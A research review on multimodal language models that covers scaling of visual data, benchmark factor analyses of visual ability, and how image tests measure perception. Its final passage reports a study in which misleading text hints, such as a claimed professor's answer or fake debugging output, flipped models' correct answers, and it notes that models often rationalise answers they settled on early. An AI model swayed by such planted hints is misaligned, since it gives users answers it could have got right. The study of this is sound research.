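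The gap between the data needs of vision and text widens as models grow. Dividing the exponents shows that the best amount of data scales with model size N as N^(0.63/0.37) for vision and N^(0.53/0.47) for text, so the ratio of visual to text data grows as N^0.57. Compared with a model of 1 billion parameters, a model of 100 billion would need 14 times as much visual data relative to text, and a model of 1 trillion would need 51 times as much. No single training run could then suit both. Tong and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts design narrows the gap, with data exponents of 0.59 for text and 0.64 for vision. With those exponents, the same formula gives a factor of about 10 instead of 51.

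These are long extrapolations from small models, and they concern models that learn to generate images. Wu and colleagues, whose models only predict text, found a much smaller difference. Their data exponent was about 0.35 for ordinary text and between 0.31 and 0.38 for text that accompanies images. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the need for so much data comes from generating images. A developer who only needs a model to read screenshots and charts may not have this problem.

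Tong and colleagues also tested something closer to LeCun's world models. Given four frames from a robot's camera and a movement command written as text, the model had to predict the next view. They then used its predictions to plan routes. Adding general video to the robot data helped more than adding the same amount of extra robot data. When the total was fixed at 200 billion tokens, performance was already competitive with 1% robot data. This is good evidence that video teaches a model something about how scenes change, but the task was visual, so it doesn't show whether video helps with problems that contain no images.

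### When the images arrive

The timing of visual training matters more for vision than for language. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared two models with 13.5 billion total parameters and 1.5 billion active, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. One received images from the start. The other trained only on text for the first 60% of the run, then received the same number of visual tokens in the remaining 40%. The model that received images from the start scored 52.9% on language tests and 41.4% on image questions, compared with 51.8% and 40.7% for the other.

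Some developers would not worry about differences of about a point, from one run each, which helps explain why a company such as DeepSeek might still add vision to a finished language model. Measurements of attention inside the models are more suggestive. In a separate set of models, the researchers varied how long they trained on text alone before adding images. The longer they did so, the less attention the model later paid to image tokens, even while answering questions about the image. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and think that a model already good at language learns to guess from the words. If so, some failures on image tests may result from the order of training, and a model could fail to benefit from images because it had barely learned to use them.

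### Vision-shaped representations in text-only reasoning

The spatial gains raise the question of what visual training changes inside a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for an answer by interfering with finished models. They averaged a model's internal vectors for text and, separately, its vectors for images. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction v. They then gave the model a problem written only in text and, in selected layers, removed the part of each vector h that lay along v:

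h ← h − (h · v) v

In Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task of judging whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. The problems contain no pictures, so accuracy should not have fallen if v mattered only for handling pictures. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on a task of judging whether a logical formula is true. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Across ten versions of six model families, the researchers found broadly the same pattern, in which spatial problems suffered more than symbolic ones.

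Multimodal training appears to have strengthened something these models had already learned from words. As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied a direction from Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images, to Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model from the same family. Performance fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on symbolic ones, so the text-only model must already have been using something similar. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that multimodal training gave the models a kind of visual imagination.

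Zhang and colleagues reach a different conclusion for Chameleon. They infer that multimodal training introduced the structure, because the direction that did so much damage in Chameleon barely affected LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of similar design, which fell 2.0 points on the route task. This is the weaker of the two controls. Chameleon trained on text and images from the start, so its internal coordinates may not match LLaMA's, and LLaMA might encode spatial information along a different direction. Zhang and colleagues report that these directions do not generally transfer between model families.

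Some results don't fit the main pattern. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, removing the direction hardly affected the route task, although it hurt performance on questions about the positions of coloured objects. In BAGEL, a model that also generates images, removing the direction cut the GSM8K arithmetic score by 53.6 points, so the direction there carried much more than spatial information. Long non-spatial tasks that require tracking many updates also depended partly on the same direction.

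The experiment shows that these models rely on the vision-related direction, but not that they reason better for having it, since a text-only model might do the same work by other means. The blank-image experiment provides that comparison, and the two sets of results are reasonably consistent. Following a route and tracking objects are among the skills that improved when the pictures were real and that suffer when researchers remove the direction.

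### Learning to reason about video from text

The findings above concern what a model learns early in training, but text has an unexpected advantage later, when developers train models to reason through problems. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that accept video and sound. The models correctly answered 94.7% of simple questions about what was in a clip. Accuracy fell to 64.1% on two-step questions built from facts that every model had got right, so the models had perceived the facts but failed to combine them.

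That is a failure of reasoning, so Cheng and colleagues tried to fix it without any video. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on text-only problems, most successfully on multiple-choice questions about written scripts of videos. They started with worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Its average score on nine tests of reasoning about video and sound rose from 39.8 to 49.4. For comparison, they also ran full audio-visual training, which reached 47.4 and took 655 GPU-hours of computing time, against 284 for the text-only training.

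To test whether the scripts had indirectly supplied visual information, Cheng and colleagues had a text-only language model invent fictional scenes, questions and answers. Training on those still raised the average score by 7.7 points. Other models also improved, though the smallest version of Google's Gemma 4 that they tried gained only 3.2 points and did worse on two of the nine tests.

As the models improved at reasoning, they became worse at perception. A short course of audio-visual training, with about 90% fewer input tokens than the full version, raised perception above its original level and kept 93.5% of the improvement in reasoning.

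This is the clearest case in which capability built on text carries over to other kinds of data. It suggests that once a model can perceive a scene, much of what it still lacks is general skill at combining facts, which takes fewer resources to teach in words. The Qwen model had already had extensive audio-visual training, so the result doesn't show that a text-only model can learn to see. The model's perception also declined while its reasoning improved, so perception doesn't follow automatically from better reasoning.

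### What remains of the text bottleneck

The training experiments give little support to the broad version of the bottleneck argument, that images improve every kind of reasoning. Adding images barely changed text loss or average language scores, and training the models to predict visual content as well did not produce a general improvement. People who argue from LeCun's byte count have to explain why tens or hundreds of billions of visual tokens made so little difference.

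These experiments may understate what images add. Most web text is not about moving through space, so a real improvement in spatial reasoning could disappear when loss is averaged over billions of words. That is probably why *More Than Seeing* found no change in text loss but a gain of more than four points on spatial tests. The models are also small, and none uses the architecture that LeCun recommends. Wu and colleagues used 250 billion text tokens, less than 1% of the 30 trillion that LeCun attributes to a modern language model. Their largest model solved about a quarter of the problems in a standard mathematics benchmark, so it was unlikely to reveal a limit on advanced reasoning. Nor would these experiments show a bottleneck that appears only after a model has exhausted its text.

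*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* includes a similar caveat. It did not test models above a trillion parameters, and it suggests that a model of that size might reason better by using image generation as an internal simulator. This is speculation, but a trial with 1.5 billion active parameters can't rule it out.

Text seems to be an inefficient way to teach a model to track where things are as they move, and images help with this even when the final problem is in words. This narrower claim is better supported, and it is close to Li's argument that spatial knowledge is hard to capture in text. The gain of a few points at 3 billion parameters is about what one would expect if text were inefficient but still usable for this purpose.

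Even that may not require pictures. In the blank-image experiment, the model without pictures used part of its compute on empty tokens. A fairer comparison would have used that compute to train it on written mazes, route descriptions and block-stacking problems, which a program can generate in any quantity. Cheng and colleagues found that invented stories could teach a model to reason about video. If training on generated mazes closed the four-point gap, the advantage of images would be mostly convenience.

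## Whether visual ability varies separately in benchmark scores

Training experiments can isolate what images contribute, but they use small models. Benchmark scores cover the leading models and can be used to test whether vision is an axis in the statistical sense. If it is, models with equal scores in mathematics and coding should differ in how well they handle images, and a model that does better on one visual test should tend to do better on others.

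### One dimension or two

Suppose four models take two text tests and two image tests. The invented scores below include two versions of the image results.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Charts, version 1 | Photos, version 1 | Charts, version 2 | Photos, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 65 | 50 | 85 | 70 |
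| D | 80 | 90 | 85 | 70 | 65 | 50 |

In version 1, the models rank in the same order on every test, 20 points apart. Anyone who knows a model's mathematics score can work out the other three, so one number per model describes the whole table.

In version 2, models that are strong at text still tend to do better on images, but model A scores lower than model B on both text tests and 20 points higher on both image tests. Describing these scores requires a second number for each model, for how well it handles images relative to text.

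Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such numbers automatically. It first subtracts each test's average, so A's scores in version 2 become −30, −30, −10 and −10. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Here every test gets a weight of 0.5, so A scores 0.5 × (−30 − 30 − 10 − 10) = −40. B also scores −40, while C and D score +40. A second component describes the differences that remain. It gives each image test a weight of +0.5 and each text test −0.5, so A and C score +20, and B and D score −20.

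To find how much of the variance (a measure of how spread out the scores are) each component accounts for, we square its scores and add them. The total is 4 × 40² = 6,400 for the general component and 4 × 20² = 1,600 for the image component, so the general component accounts for 80% of the variance, compared with all of it in version 1. A general component can therefore account for 80% of the variance even when visual ability varies enough to reverse the order of A and B.

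Factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test, including noise. A test's loading measures how strongly it reflects a factor, and when there is one factor, the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of text benchmarks in which the average loading on the general factor was 0.81, which corresponds to about 66% of the variance.

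Loadings also predict correlations between tests. If a chart test and a photo test each load 0.8 on the general factor and share nothing else, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A correlation of 0.84 would mean they share something else. A visual factor would produce higher correlations among visual tests than the general factor predicts.

Random noise also produces components, so analysts need a rule for how many to keep. In a common method called parallel analysis, they run the same calculation on random tables of the same shape and keep a component only if it is larger than the component of the same rank in nearly all of the random tables.

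### Computer use and video at opposite ends

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the benchmark scores behind the index. The largest component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. The second component was only borderline significant by parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

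These were the largest weights on that borderline component:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop tasks | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts where a dropped ball will land | −0.28 |
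| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

The post first summed up this component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?", a description that fits Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

OSWorld and VideoMME have opposite signs, so a model that is above average on both by the same amount gets +0.35 and −0.35, which cancel out. If screen use and video understanding drew mainly on one shared multimodal ability, they would probably have the same sign. "Multimodal" may therefore cover at least two abilities that developers can improve separately. OSWorld may also depend more on carrying out a long task than on seeing well, and models can do some of its tasks without relying on the screen.

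The component could equally reflect what companies chose to work on. Anthropic released computer use early and concentrated on coding agents, which would explain why Claude models did well on computer tasks, whether or not screen use and video understanding are inherently different abilities.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each need their own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

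In a deep world, vision would improve as general capability improved, while in a contingent world it would improve because developers kept buying visual data, and would fall behind if they stopped. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI took the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

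One way to tell these apart is to give many language models the same visual training. Li, Wang and colleagues did this in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026), using 34 language models from seven families to produce more than 150 vision-language models. Every model got the same type of image encoder and the same training recipe, so differences in visual training can't explain differences in the results.

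Li and colleagues used PCA to reduce more than 200 text benchmarks to three components, then combined these into one text score, S. They predicted average accuracy on 35 multimodal benchmarks with the formula

P = A × S + (B₀ − Bₘ × S) × ln D + P₀

Here D is the amount of multimodal training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. A measures how much text capability carries over, and B₀ is how much a model with S = 0 gains from more data. Bₘ reduces that gain for models that are strong at text.

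The predictions were off by 1.3 percentage points on average. The formula also worked for a model with 72 billion parameters, although every model used to fit it had 8 billion or fewer. The errors for two versions of that larger model were 1.9 and 0.7 points at the start of the measured training range.

For language models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), the fitted constants are A = 0.212, B₀ = 0.0160 and Bₘ = 0.0078. Moving from the lowest to the highest text score among the smaller models (−0.369 to 0.339) raises predicted accuracy by about 14 points at the starting amount of data, while quadrupling the multimodal data for a model with S = 0 raises it by only about 2 points (0.0160 × ln 4).

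This is good evidence that much of a model's average visual score comes from text capability, as the deep explanation predicts. But S is not simply a measure of general capability, because Li and colleagues chose its weights to predict the multimodal scores, and some text benchmarks received negative weights. At the starting amount of data, the same rise in S also corresponded to a gain in multimodal score about 1.3 times as large for Llama models as for Qwen3 models.

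The experiment is weaker evidence about commercial models, whose developers choose different encoders and amounts of visual data. Li and colleagues held the recipe fixed and used only late fusion, which removed the main ways visual ability could vary separately. Averaging 35 benchmarks also hides the difference when a model is good at charts but poor at photographs.

### Large tables with little vision in them

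Larger statistical studies usually find one dominant dimension, but several of them included almost no visual tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard on which Artificial Analysis runs every test itself. The study covers twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Its main results come from only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

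The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, or 9.53 out of a total of 12 (1 for each standardised test). The second component's variance was 0.91, below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first.

None of this tests for a visual factor. The leaderboard's only multimodal benchmark was MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images from many academic subjects. Only 204 of the 548 configurations in the raw data had an MMMU-Pro score. Zhu excluded the benchmark because requiring it would have cut the number of configurations with complete scores from 96 to at most 66.

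Keeping MMMU-Pro would not have helped much. A single test unrelated to the other twelve adds a component with a variance of exactly 1, below the 1.57 threshold from parallel analysis. Even five visual tests might not be enough. If a shared visual ability explained a fifth of the variance in each, it would contribute 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, and noise might add another 0.2. Parallel analysis would still retain only one dimension, even though the visual ability was real.

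Zhu's results for economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, show that this is a practical concern. These benchmarks did not form their own factor under the rule, but three factors drawn from the other tests predicted held-out economic scores better than a simple average did, explaining 80.8% of the variance rather than 77.1%. This was true for linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees. A visual dimension could likewise help predict scores even if it were too small for parallel analysis to keep.

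In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They took the scores from the same leaderboard and also left MMMU-Pro out of the factor analysis.

Epoch AI measured how closely model rankings agree between pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The small gap is consistent with a strong general factor, but the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the analysis doesn't show whether visual tests correlate more strongly with one another than with text tests.

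In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including visual tests. They hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Predictions were most accurate with two dimensions and got worse with more. The first dimension was general capability, and all 133 benchmarks had positive loadings on it. The second contrasted coding and long documents with web search by agents and competition mathematics. Neither dimension separated visual tests from text tests.

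Two image benchmarks fell at opposite ends of the general dimension. Vibe-Eval, which tests answering questions about pictures, had one of the five highest loadings, and OmniDocBench, which tests converting document pages into text, had one of the five lowest. General capability may be a much better predictor of how a model answers questions about a picture than of how accurately it transcribes a page.

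This is the best evidence in these studies against a large visual axis in public scores, but only 23.3% of the table was filled, mostly with scores in mathematics, coding, agentic work and general knowledge. Adding a dimension that matters only for a few tests with few scores can make predictions worse overall, because the calculation also has to estimate that dimension for every other test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked their result on smaller tables with no missing scores, but only six models had complete scores on 13 benchmarks.

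### Where individual visual tests fall

A September 2026 extension of Epoch's index fits four skills instead of one and includes human test-takers. The skills correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, and none is a visual skill. VPCT, the test with the falling ball, groups with the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. These grids are easy to write out as numbers, so the shared skill may be reasoning about unfamiliar arrangements more than eyesight.

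That grouping depends partly on the human scores. People find both VPCT and ARC-AGI easy, while many models that do well on science questions have done poorly on them, so this skill may mostly reflect a difference between people and models. Also, because only 6% of the possible scores existed, repeated runs gave different results for the four skills until the statistical model included the assumptions that experts do at least as well as ordinary people and that new versions of an AI model tend to improve.

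Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar link between visual puzzles and ARC-AGI. They gave models Raven's matrices, a test in which the solver picks the missing figure in a three-by-three grid. Scores on the image version correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.09 with a general average of other benchmarks. The 0.87 comes from six models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

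A rough clustering, also from 2026, grouped 27 benchmarks from Epoch's database by how similarly the same models performed on them. GeoBench, in which a model works out where a photograph was taken, was in a group with graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. That group also contained the Epoch Capabilities Index, so models that locate photographs well tend to be strong in general. VPCT was in a different group, with ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. These placements don't suggest a single visual cluster, but many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common, so either placement could be due to chance.

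Studies limited to visual tests suggest that vision divides into several abilities. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reported six factors among such tests. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) introduced VisFactor, a set of tests based on ones psychologists use to study human vision. Overall VisFactor scores correlated at 0.93 with a test of visual puzzles and 0.81 with MMMU-Pro, but only weakly with a test of reading text in images. However, one group of VisFactor subtests correlated at 0.93 with the reading test.

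*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) compared 18 models on 24 tasks with biological images. Pairs of tasks from the same group correlated at 0.749 on average, compared with 0.534 for pairs from different groups. Randomly shuffling the group labels very rarely produced a gap that large (p = 0.0005). This is clear evidence of separate skills within one kind of image test, but 18 models are too few to rank one pair of tasks against another.

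### Missing scores, shared dates and near-duplicates

A text-only model with excellent mathematics scores is a clear example of general capability without vision. But it has no visual scores, so researchers either leave it out or estimate the missing scores. Epoch AI based its estimates on the five most similar models, a method that would give a text-only model a score for understanding video. Such estimates also tend to strengthen patterns already in the data. Giving text-only models a zero on visual benchmarks would create a visual dimension, but that dimension would mostly reflect which developers had added image input.

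Scores for two unrelated abilities will correlate if both abilities have improved over time, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long span of releases therefore tend to correlate more strongly with one another.

Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts. The first factor then explained 59.6% of the variance that the tests have in common, down from 74.5%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from an increase of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu counted each underlying model only once, the drop was 24.1 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly due to improved training methods. A large general factor remains in either case, but some of the agreement between text and image scores probably comes from comparing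 old models with new ones.

Many entries on public leaderboards are also variants of the same model. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues studied more than 4,000 entries on a leaderboard of text benchmarks in *AI Cartography* (2026), and they warn that treating copies and modified versions as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Of the six structures they compared for the scores, the one that best predicted held-out answers combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark, though its average error was only slightly lower than with a general factor alone (0.21 against 0.23). Because general and specific abilities can coexist, a strong general factor does not rule out a visual one.

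*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors in language-model scores and noted that any factor analysis depends on the tasks it includes. For example, a table with eleven text tests and one image test will almost always look one-dimensional.

### Data that would settle the question

A better dataset would contain about 100 distinct models that accept images, all released within a few months of one another. The correlation between two tests has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. That error is 0.10 with 100 models but 0.26 with 18, which is too large to detect an excess correlation of 0.2 between two visual tests.

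A study designed to answer this question would run every model on every test with the same harness, so that nobody had to estimate missing scores. It would include as many visual tests as text tests, and the visual tests would cover different skills, such as reading small print, judging positions, following a video and operating a computer from screenshots alone. It would need several tests of each skill, because researchers can't tell from a single test whether its scores reflect a separate ability or the test's own peculiarities.

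Some tasks should come in both written and visual forms. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three psychological tests in both forms and found that the models generally did worse on the image versions. With 100 models, researchers could check whether the models whose scores drop most between the written and image versions of one test also drop most on the others. This would work only if answering the image questions required looking at the images.

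The main analysis would predict each visual score twice, first from text scores alone and then from text scores plus the other visual scores. If adding the other visual scores clearly improved the predictions, visual ability would vary separately from text ability. If video scores helped predict chart reading but not computer use, there would be more than one visual dimension.

Even a complete table of finished models could not show whether the scores rose together because of one ability or because of broad investment. Finding out would take an experiment like the one by Li and colleagues that varied the visual data and the image encoder as well as the language model. The contingent explanation would fit vision better if extra visual training raised only the visual scores and better language models did little to raise them. The deep explanation would fit better if better language models raised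 nearly all the visual scores and extra visual data added little.

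## How well models see, and whether image tests measure it

An image question can test several things at once, some of which have little to do with sight. In the text of one geometry problem, two straight lines cross, angle 1 is 50 degrees, and the task is to find angle 2. The options are 50, 40, 140 and 130 degrees. Someone who hasn't seen the diagram can still rule out 40 and 140, because two angles at such a crossing are either equal or add up to 180 degrees. The diagram is needed only to choose between 50 and 130.

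In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters each. Both answered 130. They used a correct rule about neighbouring angles, but these angles are opposite each other, so the answer is 50. Guessing between 50 and 130 without the diagram would have given them an even chance of being right.

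### Scores without the picture

The obvious control is to run the same test again without the images. Suppose a test has four options per question, so that guessing scores 25%. A model scores 80% with the images and 45% without them. The share of its above-chance score that depends on the images is

(sighted − blind) / (sighted − chance) = (80 − 45) / (80 − 25) = 35/55, or about 64%

The other 20 points above chance may come from memorised questions or from background knowledge that made the picture unnecessary. The model may also have only narrowed the options. If the text rules out two of the four options in 80% of the questions and none in the rest, a model without the images would score 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 25 = 45% on average by guessing among the remaining options, even though the text doesn't settle any single answer.

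The 35 points are only an estimate of what vision contributes. The model may have used the picture on some questions that it could also have guessed without it, which would make 35 too low. If the model refuses to answer when the picture is missing, its score without pictures will understate what it knows, and 35 will be too high.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues, in *MMMU-Pro*, tried to deal with the problem when they built the test. They started from MMMU, an older set of questions on academic subjects with accompanying figures, and made three changes:

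1. They removed the questions that text-only models could answer.
2. They added more answer options. Going from four options to ten, for example, cuts the score from guessing from 25% to 10%, and it makes eliminating one or two options less useful.
3. They added a version in which the question itself is part of the image, so the model receives no separate text to work from.

The first change works only as well as the text-only models used for the filtering. A newer model with broader knowledge may answer some of the remaining questions without the images, so a high score today needs to be compared with the same model's score when the images are withheld. The third change also makes the test partly a measure of reading printed words, which is a different visual skill from understanding a figure.

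### Current scores and the change since 2025

MMMU-Pro no longer distinguishes between the best models. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks independently, has stopped testing new models on it because scores have saturated. Its *MMMU Pro* page lists three Claude models at the top, within 1.4 points of one another.

Two newer tests leave models more room to improve. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images, with tasks such as reading a value off a laboratory gel or checking a plasmid digest. Each model attempts every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of 200 work assignments based on architectural drawings, engineering schematics, clinical scans and similar files. The model has to produce a finished report, spreadsheet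 or marked-up image, which another model grades against about 70 criteria.

A fourth test uses ordinary photographs and documents. *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*, from the computer-vision software vendor Roboflow, describes 67 tasks in understanding objects, judging positions, reading documents, finding defects and counting.

| Test | Scores | Date |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 90.6%, Claude Opus 5 89.9%, Claude Fable 5 89.3% | September 2026 |
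| VIALS-AA | Gemini 4 Carbon 64%, GPT-6 Astra 63%, Claude Opus 5.5 61% | November 2026 |
| MKA | Claude Fable 5.2 57%, Gemini 4 Carbon 54%, Claude Opus 5.5 53% | November 2026 |
| Roboflow's tasks | GPT-6 Astra 83.4%, Claude Fable 5 74.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.6% | 2026 |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable. The VIALS-AA rule lowers scores by design. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi solved 45% all three times and Astra solved 63%. The MKA figure is a weighted share of the harder grading criteria, and a model can lose points for poor writing or a badly built spreadsheet as well as for misreading a drawing.

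Small gaps within a row don't mean much either. Gemini 4 Carbon's three-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on VIALS-AA is a difference of about five questions, and one question in Roboflow's set is worth 1.5 points.

Roboflow's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, is the clearest measure of recent change. Averaged over the five kinds of task, the error rate was 42.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16.6% for Astra, a reduction of about three fifths, though Astra scored higher on only four of the five. Astra ranked second of 63 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro fortieth.

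Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that video tests measure reasoning in large part, since the models they tested could usually identify what was in a clip but often failed to combine the facts.

### A faint spot on a gel

One VIALS-AA question illustrates a visual error by a 2026 model. The image shows a gel on which a laboratory has separated proteins by weight, with a scale down the side. The model has to find the spot labelled 22 and estimate the protein's weight, much like reading a value off a chart. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa).

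GPT-6 Astra opened the image, made and viewed a copy four times as large, and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns, in which it wrote code to measure the pixel positions of the scale marks, sharpened the contrast and calculated the weight from the spot's position. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, then answered 50 to 70.

Grok's error appears to come from using the position of the printed number "22" instead of the faint spot it labels. Sonnet measured the number as level with about 53 kDa on the scale and the spot at about 48.7 kDa.

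The label and the spot are 13 pixels apart vertically in an image 412 pixels wide, which is less than half the height of a 32-pixel patch. Enlarging the image fourfold widens the gap to 52 pixels. This adds no information, but it gives the model separate tokens for the label and the spot, which may be why this simple step was enough for Astra.

Models that looked more did not reliably score higher across the whole test. Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to Sol's 59%.

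The tools also make it harder to tell what the test measures. When Sonnet located the spot by calculating with pixel values, it used code for part of the task that would otherwise have required perception. A text-only model with the same code tools could attempt that calculation, although it would have trouble knowing which faint smudge to measure. A high score on VIALS-AA is therefore good evidence that a system can extract facts from scientific images, but weaker evidence of what the model sees in its image tokens.

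### Words in place of pictures

Text-only models would lose little by lacking sight if a written description could replace the picture. MathVerse partly tests this by presenting each problem in five versions that move information from the text into the diagram. All five include the diagram, so comparing them shows how much the text helps a model that also receives the image.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues published counts of right and wrong answers for two versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. Developers had trained one to follow instructions and the other to reason at length before answering. These are the resulting scores on 436 problems:

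| What the text contains | Instruction-trained | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Full description and question | 77.5% | 70.4% |
| Shorter description | 74.3% | 65.8% |
| Key conditions only | 68.8% | 64.7% |
| The question only | 68.1% | 61.0% |
| Nothing (all of it is in the image) | 57.8% | 58.3% |

The instruction-trained model lost almost 20 points between the first row and the last. About half of that loss came at the final step, when the question was moved into the image, so some of it may reflect trouble reading the question rather than the diagram. The reasoning-trained model lost 12 points, mostly before that step.

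Text helps here because a few facts are usually enough to describe a geometry diagram, such as which lines are parallel and which angle is 50 degrees. Someone can write those down without knowing what the question will be. But a caption for the gel might accurately say that it shows about thirty numbered protein spots beside a scale, and still be useless for this question unless the writer had happened to measure spot 22. Captions can help with questions about the main contents of a picture, but they are much less useful for questions about a detail that nobody thought to mention. This fits the finding by Koepke and colleagues that text and vision models agree on broad categories but not on fine distinctions.

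Images can affect a model in ways that neither a caption nor the model's own explanation captures. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) added simple symbols to unrelated tasks. They found that a red heart could push models towards solving simple coding problems with recursion, meaning functions that call themselves. Captions did not account for the effect, and the models' explanations of the symbols did not match how the symbols changed their behaviour. The findings are preliminary, and the effect is hardly a useful skill.

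A more surprising substitute for the picture is its raw data. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) converted a picture of a playing card, 100 pixels wide and 150 high, into a text file of 45,000 colour values, three per pixel. They asked GPT-6 Astra to read the file without using any other tool and say what it was. They didn't mention cards or give the picture's dimensions, but Astra's best guess, the jack of spades, was right. It gave the same answer for a version 94 pixels wide.

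Without the width, a reader of the file doesn't know that vertically adjacent pixels are 300 numbers apart. Astra must have worked out enough of the layout to recognise a white card with a coloured design that repeats upside down. A list of pixel values loses structure, as Koepke and colleagues pointed out, but a strong model could recover some of it for at least one picture.

The card had a very familiar design, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar images. The method also used far more tokens than an ordinary image of the card, which would fit in a four-by-five grid of patches, or 20 image tokens.

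### When text and picture disagree

The same study by Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, published in April 2026, looked at how models combine the two sources while they reason. It covered 18 versions of Qwen and InternVL, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The researchers interrupted each model's written reasoning after every step and recorded how likely it was to give each answer at that point.

The models tended to settle on an answer early and then produce reasoning to support it. In one test with no step limit, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model reached its final answer at a median of step 6 when it was right and step 1 when it was wrong. If it misread the diagram at the start, the later steps usually built on the misreading.

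Reasoning was also less dependable when the facts had to come from the picture. The researchers measured its net gain, which is the share of wrong first answers that reasoning corrects minus the share of right first answers that it spoils. For the instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the counts behind the table above give

- with the full text: 96/164 − 30/272 = 58.5% − 11.0% = 47.5 points
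- with everything in the image: 146/283 − 47/153 = 51.6% − 30.7% = 20.9 points

The model fixed nearly as large a share of its mistakes in both cases, but it changed correct answers to wrong ones almost three times as often when everything was in the image. The reasoning-trained version fell from 55.9 points to 34.6. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues describe the opposite trend for instruction-trained models as a group, so the first result may not be typical.

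They then added misleading hints, each a line of text recommending a wrong answer. They used the MathVerse version in which the entire problem is in the image, and kept only problems that the model normally got right, which showed that it could solve them from the picture. A claim that a Stanford professor had given the wrong answer changed more responses than the same suggestion from the user. A fake line of debugging output had the weakest effect.

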